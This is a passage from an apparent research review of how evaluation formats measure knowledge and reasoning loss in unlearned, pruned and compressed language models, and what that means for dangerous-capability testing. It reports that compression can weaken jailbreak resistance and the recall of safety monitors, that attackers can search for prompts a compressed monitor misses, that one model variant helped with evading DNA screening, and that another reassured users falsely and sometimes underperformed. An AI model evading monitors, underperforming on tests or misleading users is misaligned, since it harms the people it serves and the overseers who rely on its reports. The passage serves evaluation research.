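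After NPO, leakage in Qwen-2.5-VL-7B fell from 82.4% to 74.3%, and accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same people fell only slightly, from 28.8% to 25.8%. NPO had removed little knowledge, so the remaining leakage isn't good evidence that final answers hid what the model still knew. Gradient ascent gives better evidence, because it cut fill-in-the-blank accuracy by 30% of its original value but leakage by only 11%. A developer who checked only final answers would have overestimated the forgetting. Some chains would name the right country by luck, but Li and colleagues don't report the leakage of a model that never saw these people. R²MU, a method aimed at the chain of thought, brought leakage down further, to 66.2%, but it damaged reasoning badly, and its models often got stuck repeating words such as "wait".

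Multi-hop questions, which need a fact as one step towards a different answer, could expose the same kind of leftover knowledge. A model that has unlearned that a woman lives in Japan may fail to say where she lives, yet answer "yen" when asked which currency she pays her rent in. Paraphrases don't test this, because the answer to every paraphrase is still the deleted fact. Letter scoring also tests it poorly, because the model has to find the intermediate fact without writing it down. A wrong answer to a multi-hop question may mean that the fact is gone, or that unlearning damaged the model's ability to combine facts, as NPO apparently did with arithmetic. Researchers can separate these two explanations by asking the model questions of the same form about people whose details it was not meant to unlearn.

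A model can also pass all these tests and regain the knowledge later. On MUSE Books, rounding an NPO model's weights to 4 bits raised its score on the forgotten material from 2.1 to 30.3. A small amount of further training also often brings back knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

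## What each test format detects and what it misses

On a written test, a model loses the mark whether it miscalculates, never stops writing or states its answer in a form the grader can't recognize. A low score can therefore overstate how much reasoning the model has lost. Multiple choice scores can hide lost reasoning, but they can also overstate the loss, because some models can work out an answer but then pick the wrong option.

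### Solutions that never end

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They let each model write up to 16,384 tokens on problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500. For each problem the original model had solved, they recorded whether the pruned model solved it, finished with a wrong answer or failed to finish.

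At 50% sparsity, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 91.7% of these problems, got 4.5% wrong and left 3.8% unfinished. At 60% sparsity, it solved 77.8%, got 5.4% wrong and left 16.8% unfinished. Almost all the additional failures were unfinished solutions. The share of wrong answers was already about 5% at 10% sparsity, so ordinary variation between sampled answers may account for much of it.

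At 60% sparsity, 41% of the Qwen model's unfinished solutions had already reached the right answer, typically after about 2,100 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues identified these solutions by searching for the correct result after phrases such as "thus the answer". After reaching the answer, the model went back over its work, often repeating earlier paragraphs until it ran out of tokens. If the same share applies to the problems that the original model solved, counting these solutions as correct would raise the pruned model's result from 78% to about 85%.

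The other 59% of unfinished solutions never stated the right answer, so a failure to stop can't explain everything. Nguyen and colleagues found further support for this when they let unfinished solutions to the AIME 2025 competition problems continue to 65,536 tokens. At 50% sparsity, the Qwen model finished 36 of its 51 unfinished solutions, but only 2 were correct. The unpruned model finished 20 of its 24, and none was correct. On problems this hard, a model often keeps writing because it hasn't found the answer.

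Making the model answer is a more direct test of how much accuracy it loses by not stopping. Pruning to 60% sparsity lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 accuracy from 88.4% to 67.6%, and 19 of those 21 points matched a rise in unfinished solutions. Cutting off the pruned model's thinking at 8,192 tokens and making it answer raised accuracy only to 70.8%. Instead adding a vector to its activations that pushed it towards finishing raised accuracy to 72.5%. Neither method is perfect, so these gains are a low estimate of the accuracy lost by not stopping, but they are far smaller than the 19 points matched by unfinished solutions.

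Programming produced more real errors than mathematics did. At 50% sparsity, the smaller Qwen model wrote faulty code for 24% of the LiveCodeBench problems that the original had solved and left 11% unfinished. At 60% sparsity, it wrote faulty code for 27% and left 48% unfinished. No fixed correction for unfinished answers would work for both mathematics and code, or at every level of pruning.

### When multiple choice fails first

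Pruning can also make multiple choice scores collapse suddenly. In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed layers one at a time from three models and tracked the decision margin, which is the correct option's logit minus the highest wrong option's logit, averaged over all the questions. They calculated it after every layer by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the vectors at that depth. In the original Llama3-8B, the margin was negative until layer 18 of 32 and positive afterwards. Removing layers beyond that point shrank the margin, but the correct option mostly still had the highest logit. When they then removed earlier layers too, the margin stayed negative to the end of the network and accuracy collapsed. The pruned models then tended to choose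 the same option whatever the question.

Qwen3-4B reached a positive margin only at layer 30 of 36 and could lose fewer layers before it collapsed. Across all combinations of model and test, the correlation between the depth of this transition and the share of layers a model could lose was −0.96. With only three models, this pattern is promising but not yet a rule for pruning others.

Shi and colleagues argue that the collapsed models kept their knowledge but could no longer form a decision. After half of Llama3-8B's layers were removed, its final vectors, averaged over the text, still resembled those at layer 24 of the original model, but its final vector at the answer position resembled the one at layer 9. But similar vectors are weak evidence of intact knowledge. In a pruned Qwen model whose generated text was breaking down, He and colleagues found that similarity declined only gradually.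 Shi and colleagues also didn't test written answers, so we can't tell whether the collapsed models could still have written them.

The damage varied a lot between tests. With layers 17 and 18 missing, Llama3-8B scored 41% on MMLU, compared with 65% when only layer 19 was missing. After correction for guessing, it retained 41% of its score. On PIQA and BoolQ, which have two options per question, it retained about 90%. Perhaps the model could still judge the answers but had trouble connecting them with one of four labels. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats multiple choice this way, as a decision followed by a separate step that binds it to an option.

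Developers can easily check whether a model favors one answer letter by counting how often it picks each. If it picks A on 80% of questions when the correct answers are spread evenly, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge. The pruned Llama that fell to chance on MMLU after retraining on Alpaca may have had this bias.

Unaltered models also lose marks this way. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reports that Llama chose a wrong option after a valid calculation in about 9% of its multiple choice outputs, for example because it converted units incorrectly. In another 14% of Llama's outputs, and in 29% of Gemma's, the model mishandled the option "Something else" and kept recalculating to reach one of the listed numbers.

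In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found a much larger gap. Qwen2.5-7B solved 91.6% of GSM8K when it answered in its own words but only 47.8% when it had to choose from four options. The main obstacle was probably having to choose at once, without writing any working, rather than the options themselves. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the right option from the model's internal vectors, and it reached only 50.3%. The model apparently hadn't worked out the answer to most of the questions it got wrong by the time it had to choose.

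On TruthfulQA, the same model scored 58.8% when given options and 41.7% when answering in its own words. The classifier reached 80.1%, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model held correct answers that it didn't choose. But the classifier may have learned what the true options on this test look like. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer a two-option version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions, and it got 83% right. On MMLU's science and technology questions, Park and colleagues' classifier beat the model by only 0.2 points, so there was little sign of unused knowledge.

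### Agreement with human graders

Chandak and colleagues compared test formats by how well each one reproduced a correct verdict on a model's own written answers. They measured agreement with Scott's π,

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If half of all the marks are "correct", a π of 0.26 means that the graders agree on 63% of answers, and a π of 0.97 means that they agree on 98.5%.

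The first comparison used the hardest MATH problems, because software can check those answers exactly. Cloze scoring of Qwen2.5-7B barely agreed with the exact check, with an agreement score (π) of 0.07. Ordinary multiple choice reached 0.26, and 85% of its errors were credit for problems that the model couldn't solve by itself. DeepSeek-V3, judging answers without a reference, reached 0.72. In answer matching, a model only decides whether a response matches the reference answer, and a model with just 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

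In another variant, the model had to judge each option separately, accepting the right one and rejecting all the others. The model's accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. The two methods often credited different problems. A format can therefore give the right average without reliably showing which problems a model has stopped solving.

The comparison favours answer matching somewhat, because the matcher grades the same text as the exact check, whereas multiple choice makes the model answer again under a new prompt. A second written attempt would also disagree with the first on some problems, so the π between two written attempts would show how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from multiple choice itself.

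For MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which no program can mark exactly, two people graded answers from four leading models, often searching the web and averaging more than a minute per answer. Small matchers came close to human agreement. Judges without a reference answer accepted too many wrong answers, which made up more than 80% of the best judge's errors. The researchers had to drop more than half of the questions, mostly because they were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. Answer matching also doesn't suit summaries, proofs or code, where correct responses can differ widely.

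Multiple choice gives undeserved credit partly because the options contain clues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer from the options alone, without the question, and it scored 39% on MMLU and 87% on HellaSwag. Guessing would score 25% on either. A model without this training may not use the same clues, but a pruned model could keep part of its HellaSwag score by recognising the wrong endings, which are machine-written.

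*Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses in answer matching by having models pad their answers, list several answers when unsure, or give the right answer and then contradict it. Scores usually fell. When the matcher could only grade answers as correct or incorrect, listing several answers turned a wrong mark into a right one in at most 9% of cases on GPQA-Diamond. One matcher, Gemma-2-2B, was far too lenient and sometimes marked every answer in a group correct, so developers should check a new matcher against a sample graded by hand. The study also discarded corrupted answers, such as those made up mostly of stray characters, before grading. Badly pruned models produce this kind of text, so the study doesn't establish that matchers grade it reliably.

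The reference answer can also cause errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a correct answer that a judge marked wrong because the references were out of date, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges whose own knowledge interferes with the reference they were given. An answer can also get undeserved credit by luck. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) found five answers in which the model reported finding nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. Such errors largely cancel in a before-and-after comparison, unless the altered model has become vaguer or wordier.

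Researchers disagree on whether the format changes which model looks best. Chandak and colleagues found that the rankings of several models changed when they switched from multiple choice to answer matching. By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 answers in both formats and found that the differences between models remained, although multiple choice gave only an upper bound on accuracy in ordinary use. Both studies compared unaltered models, so *ShortOPD* (2026) is more relevant to a developer choosing between altered versions. Its method for retraining pruned models beat ordinary distillation by 6.4 to 9.0 points on written tests but by only 0.9 to 2.1 points on multiple choice.

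### Seven formats compared

In the table, "stepwise problems" are mathematics problems with written working, and "long agent tasks" are jobs in which a model uses tools over many turns.

| Format | Loss it detects | Loss it masks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option likelihood | Lost recall; general collapse | Failures to write, stop or carry steps | Trouble with letters; one favourite option | One pass per question or per option |
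| Choice after written reasoning | Broken text; lost steps on hard questions | Answers that the model can reach by elimination | Right working but wrong letter; no letter that the grader can find | Hundreds to thousands of tokens |
| Open short answer | Answers that are no longer the model's first choice | Failures that appear only in long text | Correct paraphrases; outdated references | A few dozen tokens and a matcher |
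| Stepwise problems | Miscalculation; compounding errors; failure to stop | Damage too mild to affect easy problems; faulty steps that still lead to the right number | Token limit too low; unreadable final answer | Hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens |
| Code with tests | Small slips, such as a wrong bracket | Bugs that the tests don't cover | Garbled code markers; missing software | Similar, plus a safe place to run the code |
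| Long agent tasks | Losing track of the task; failure to recover from mistakes | Moderate losses, when there are few tasks | Tool faults; time limits | Minutes to hours per attempt |
| Perplexity or KL divergence | Small changes in the prediction of each token | Failures that arise only in the model's own writing | Harmless changes of wording | One pass over a fixed text; KL also needs the original model |

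Grading needs particular care when a model writes out its reasoning before choosing an option, because the evaluator has to find the answer in the text. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) documents inconsistencies in how evaluators score multiple choice answers. Likelihood scoring avoids searching the text for an answer, but evaluators still have to choose what to score. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), accuracy differed by 2 to 3 points depending on whether the researchers scored single letters or longer sequences.

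Perplexity and KL divergence take little compute and are very sensitive, but they normally measure how a model predicts text it didn't write. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, when the Qwen model at 60% sparsity read the original model's solutions, it gave the end-of-thinking token an average probability above 92% where the original had stopped. But when it wrote its own solutions, it often never reached such a point. At 70% sparsity, the probability fell to about 4%, so testing the model on the original's solutions would have been enough to reveal the damage.

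A more specific reading test can show earlier that a model tends to loop. Nguyen and colleagues compared the probability that pruned models would repeat the previous paragraph with the probability that they would move on. Moving on remained more likely, but by a smaller margin as sparsity rose. Average perplexity on good text would largely miss this change, because such text contains few loops.

### How many questions a test needs

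Consider again an intervention that lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 96%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

questions per model. The constant is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For single steps, the formula gives about 420 questions. For twenty-step chains, where the success rates are 82% and 44%, it gives 22, or about 27 with a standard correction for small samples.

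The 22 chains contain 440 steps, so the models do about as much work as on 420 single-step questions. Chains mainly reduce the number of questions to write and answers to grade, though long ones can also reveal loops and lost intermediate results. A four-option test would need about 570 single-step questions instead of 420, because guessing narrows the difference to 99.25% against 97%.

These figures assume that each model answers its own set of questions. If both models answer the same questions, the developer can compare only the flips, which are the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Ten losses against two gains, for example, would be significant at the 5% level.

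Pairing, which means testing both models on the same questions, helps more when fewer answers flip between right and wrong. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. Detecting this drop would take about 2,900 questions per model if the models get separate questions. If they share questions, about 430 are enough when 5% of answers flip, and about 1,300, almost the whole GSM8K test set, when 15% do. In the single-step example, pairing reduces the number of questions needed from 420 to about 260 if every flip is from right to wrong, but doesn't reduce it if the two models' errors are unrelated.

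Sampling more answers per question can't fully replace adding questions. Four answers to each of the 30 AIME problems make 120 results, but answers to the same problem tend to be all right or all wrong, because some problems are easy for the model and others are too hard. If the correlation between these answers is 0.6, the 120 results estimate the model's accuracy only about as precisely as 43 independent ones.

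### A minimal test set

A developer can detect most of these failures with a few hundred questions. About 300 could be factual questions with short, unambiguous answers. The original and modified models each answer every question twice, once in their own words and once from a list of plausible options. The main result is the share of questions that the modified model gets right only when given options, out of those the original model got right in both formats. Running the original model a second time shows how large this share would be without the modification. The developer should also record how often each model picks each letter.

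Another 250 questions could be program-generated arithmetic problems with fresh numbers, 50 each with one, two, four, eight and sixteen steps. Fifty problems are about enough at eight steps, and more than enough at sixteen, to detect a fall in accuracy per step from 99% to 96%. If the altered model fails many one-step problems, its calculation is damaged. If it fails only the long ones, small errors may be compounding, or the model may be losing track or failing to stop. Developers who need to preserve harder reasoning should add problems that the original model solves perhaps 70% to 90% of the time, because GSM8K scores can stay high while scores on the harder AIME collapse.

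Each model should answer every arithmetic problem about four times, with the same sampling settings and token limit. The developer should average the results for each problem instead of counting it as solved if any one answer is correct.

Graders should label every written answer as correct, wrong, unfinished or unparseable (finished, but with no answer the grader could find). Two altered models could each solve 60% of the problems but fail differently on the rest. One that gets 38% wrong and leaves 2% unfinished has probably lost some ability to reason or calculate. If the other gets 5% wrong and leaves 35% unfinished, the developer should cut off its thinking and make it answer, to see how many solutions were nearly complete. The developer should also read a sample of the unparseable answers, because a misplaced answer marker needs only a better grader, while strings of stray characters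 are a sign of serious damage.

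## Consequences for measuring dangerous capabilities

Developers test models for dangerous capabilities to support claims such as "this model can't help a novice make a biological weapon", "unlearning removed its knowledge of virology" or "the compressed version is as safe as the original". The same multiple choice score can be useful evidence for one of these claims but almost worthless for another.

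### Ruling out a capability

A developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something should make the test easy, because a model that fails an easy test will probably fail the real task too. Multiple choice is a cautious format for this purpose, because picking an answer from a list is usually easier than writing one. It may overstate how well the model can use what it knows, but that mistake only leads to unnecessary precautions.

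A low score doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The pruned Llama that scored no better than guessing on MMLU still solved a quarter of the GSM8K problems. A model may also score low because it refuses to answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower the scores on some biology tests, so the company took several results from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. That version also occasionally refused or underperformed. A cautious developer would test a version trained not to refuse, let it reason and use tools, ask the questions with and without answer options, and take the best result.

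Long tasks are a more realistic test, but developers can run only a limited number of them. If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is still almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. An exam with hundreds of questions gives a more precise score, but it doesn't measure how well the model does the task.

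Showing that a model has a capability takes much less evidence than showing that it lacks one. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, GPT-6 Astra found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system kernel and built working exploits for them. Before the release, OpenAI had said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* only that it could not rule out capabilities at that level.

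Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route. If every capability in the set is necessary, a model that lacks one of them can't follow that route. A low score on a multiple choice test can help establish this if the missing capability is knowledge, but not if it is, say, keeping a procedure on track for several weeks.

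### Showing that knowledge is gone

Developers hope a model will fail the test after unlearning, so an easy test no longer guarantees a cautious assessment. A broken model can seem to have forgotten the subject, and a model that lacks the knowledge can seem to have it if the questions contain shortcuts.

A convincing case that a model has lost a fact would need several results together. The model should write normally about related subjects and answer correctly when a passage supplies the fact. Without the passage, it should fail questions about the fact in every format about as often as a model that never learned it, and need about as much training to learn it.

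The retraining test matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker can retrain them. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer may need to show only that users can't extract the knowledge. A model that breaks down when asked about the subject might be enough for that, if the developer accepts the damage to harmless questions on related topics.

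### Showing that a compressed model is equivalent

Equivalence is the hardest of these claims to support with a multiple choice score, because it covers everything the model does. Suppose an original and a compressed model answer the same 1,000 questions, and 5% of the answers change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy then runs from about −2 to +2 points. The developer can rule out a loss of more than about 2 points on that exam, but the result doesn't measure changes in long answers or refusals.

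Von Rad and colleagues measured refusals and other kinds of reliability directly, using 30 datasets. Their safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful. The table compares retention on this score with average retention on multiple choice knowledge tests, not corrected for guessing.

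| Model and method | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, AWQ | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPTQ | 99.9% | 84.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Minitron-Width | 95.1% | 84.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 61.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, GPTQ | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone | 91.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda 50% | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda 2:4 | 82.8% | 89.3% |

Across all 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between overall performance retention and safety retention was −0.04. The correlations for fairness (0.36) and privacy (0.33) weren't statistically significant either, but truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with performance (0.73, 0.86 and 0.90). Von Rad and colleagues conclude that a compressed model can pass every capability benchmark even if it has become worse at resisting jailbreaks or handling private data.

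The practical advice is sound, but 17 models are too few to show that performance and safety are unrelated. With a sample this small, a correlation of −0.04 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to +0.5. Pooling the two model families also hides a weak relationship, because the Qwen models kept more of their performance than the LLaMA models but less of their safety. Calculated from the published scores for each family separately, the correlation is about 0.2, which is still much too weak to predict safety from performance. Retention on the multiple choice knowledge tests is no better a predictor of safety, with a correlation of −0.14 across all 17 models.

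One reason for the weak relationship may be that badly damaged models look safe. Pruning LLaMA with Wanda at 2:4 sparsity left its MMLU score close to chance, yet the model kept 96% of its safety score. In Qwen, moving from unstructured 50% sparsity to 2:4 lowered knowledge retention but raised safety retention from 77% to 89% with Wanda and from 78% to 92% with SparseGPT. A model that can no longer write a useful answer can't comply with a harmful request. Developers therefore need to check that a compressed model still writes properly before trusting a good safety score.

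An average safety score can also hide a specific failure. If LLaMA's jailbreak resistance really fell from 87 to 37 under GPTQ, the model kept only 43% of it, but its overall safety retention was still 84%. If the three parts of the score count equally, the other two must have averaged about 105% retention.

### Compressed monitors and classifiers

Developers also use models to watch for misuse. Anthropic, for example, lists real-time classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. These monitors have to read a lot of text quickly, so developers have an incentive to compress them.

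Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The original monitor misses 5 of these and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless ones. A compressed copy misses 25 but wrongly flags only 980. Both make 1,005 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy, but the copy misses five times as many harmful conversations. Real flips can offset each other similarly, as they did in the judge model rounded to 4 bits. An attacker who can try many prompts can also search for the ones the compressed monitor misses.

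Compression can also cause a monitor that uses a probability threshold to miss conversations it would previously have flagged. Suppose the monitor flags every conversation to which it assigns at least a 1% probability of being harmful, and it assigns one conversation 1.5%. If compression lowers the logit for "harmful" by 0.5 relative to "harmless", the probability drops to 0.9% and the conversation is no longer flagged. A test that records only the more probable label would show no change, because that label was "harmless" both times. The developer can often correct this by setting a new threshold, but first has to notice the shift.

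MMLU is a poor test for a monitor, but the multiple choice format suits one, because a monitor's job is to pick a label. A good test would use labelled conversations and the same threshold as in actual use, and would count missed harms separately from false alarms. Monitoring may also be getting harder. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well others can monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought.

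A working classifier can also hide a problem in the model behind it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asks a model for help evading the screening that synthetic DNA companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Variants with all the production safeguards refused every time, but an early variant with the separate biological classifiers switched off rarely refused.

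SecureBio's biology benchmarks showed mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump, so they would not have revealed the missing refusals. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. A developer who checks only a compressed model's capabilities, or only the complete system, could miss the same kind of failure, although this case didn't involve compression.

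### How developers test now

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. These are the results of some of the tests that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5.1:

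| Test | Format | Result | Level that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Multiple choice, with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Two long-form virology tasks | Agentic | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Evading DNA screening | Design, with automatic grading | All criteria met for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10, by at least one method |
| Expert red teaming in biology | Experts rate the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | No set level |

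The VCT is the only multiple choice test. Its result, together with the rest of the evidence, supported Anthropic's view that the model may have reached CB-1. Anthropic had already decided to treat earlier models as if they had reached it. The company therefore uses the high score as a reason for precautions and doesn't use any multiple choice score to declare the model safe.

Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2 because it had weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor calibration on technical matters, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. A multiple choice exam couldn't have provided these reasons. Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold also require more than choosing an answer. In one, which 57 people had previously taken, the model has to analyse and design RNA sequences. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an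 outside review by MCNAIR, notes that Anthropic's assessment now concentrates on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers, because the company already treats several models as having reached CB-1. A few more points on the VCT would be unlikely to change the decision on either CB-1 or CB-2.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the successors, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic decided that this model hadn't reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but asks what result would have changed the decision. Without a level set in advance, even a realistic exercise leaves the developer a lot of room for judgement.

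OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments", so it is easier to see which results affect the rating.

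OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures from the multiple choice benchmark LAB-Bench. It also includes a multi-select test of virology troubleshooting, in which several options can be right. If a question has five options and the model must mark every one correctly, blind guessing succeeds once in 32 tries, so multi-select questions can be much stricter than ordinary four-option ones. The VCT probably isn't an ordinary four-option exam either, since experts averaged 22.1% on it and guessing on a four-option exam would average 25%.

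OpenAI is also trying out tests that come closer to research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several. For one, Bio-Probe, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model has to estimate how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test avoids answers the model could have memorised, but it is small. If each result yields one independent question, a score of 70% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

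Another exercise simulated several weeks of laboratory work on three harmless organisms. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The exercise tests the long chain of dependent steps that an exam leaves out, although a simulation can't include everything that can go wrong in a real laboratory. OpenAI hasn't yet set a level at which the result would cause concern. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at combining known biological ideas into new threats.

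Cybersecurity ratings depend more directly on performing the task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level because, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. A multiple choice score can't establish that ability. Anthropic likewise reports cyber results from tests such as ExploitGym and one named after Firefox 147.

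Google uses the critical capability levels described above, with a separate alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers risks in weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Cheap tests work well for this kind of alert, because a false alarm only leads to further testing.

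### Exam scores and practical help

Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the expert average on the VCT, but the experts who worked with it were less impressed than that score might suggest. Anthropic asked them to rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model provides information that saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading expert.

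These ratings may understate the help a novice would get, since experts already know much of what the model can tell them. But the model's mistakes may hinder novices more. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and some figures for yields and doses were guesses. Until someone challenged it, the model also tended to assure users that practical obstacles weren't a problem. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of the errors, while others carried them forward. A novice who can't tell a guess from a fact may therefore gain much less than we would expect from the VCT score.

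Another of Anthropic's exercises tested whether the model could make up for missing expertise. Five biologists with PhDs, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. The two teams that included a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher on average than the teams without one, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

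Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. This is encouraging for defence and worrying for misuse, but all five teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't measure how much the model helped. The task also required only a written plan, which nobody had to make work in a laboratory.

In a similar exercise, Mythos 5.2 apparently sped up the work considerably without producing a plan that was likely to succeed. In passages from Anthropic's card that Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility,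 and a team of phage experts wrote the best one.

These comparisons don't settle whether exam scores predict practical help, because they involve few models and rely on people's estimates of what they could have done alone. A controlled trial would randomly assign novices to carry out harmless laboratory procedures with either a model or only ordinary web search. A trial with one model could measure how much it helps, but repeating the trial with several would show whether models with higher VCT scores help novices more.

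### The case for keeping multiple choice

Open-ended tests also have serious grading problems. Three chemists rated the same model anywhere from "no useful information" to expert-level guidance. Anthropic plans to drop its test of whether models can evade DNA screening, partly because the automatic grader may reject valid designs and pass ones that wouldn't work biologically. A multiple choice answer key can contain errors too, but they apply equally to every model.

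Multiple choice questions also don't require a model to write dangerous instructions, which makes the results easier to store and share. OpenAI, by contrast, did not publish the specific findings of its exercise with the two pandemic experts because doing so could create a risk.

Another advantage is that scores can be compared over time, as long as the procedure stays the same. When Anthropic updated its VCT software to support newer models, Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, but they show that a change of a few points between two published scores may come from the test software.

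The strongest practical argument is that altered models can be made in minutes, so nobody can organise a 16-hour exercise with experts for each one. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Wanda pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B in 41 seconds and GPTQ quantized it in ten minutes. Anthropic says it may skip its most demanding investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

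That policy makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a compressed model will rarely be more capable than the original. It makes less sense for refusals and monitoring, which can get worse while capability scores stay the same. A developer with dozens of compressed versions can use multiple choice tests to discard the obviously damaged ones in minutes. The remaining few need a minimal set of tests with written answers, jailbreak attempts and, if they will serve as monitors, a count of the harmful conversations they miss.
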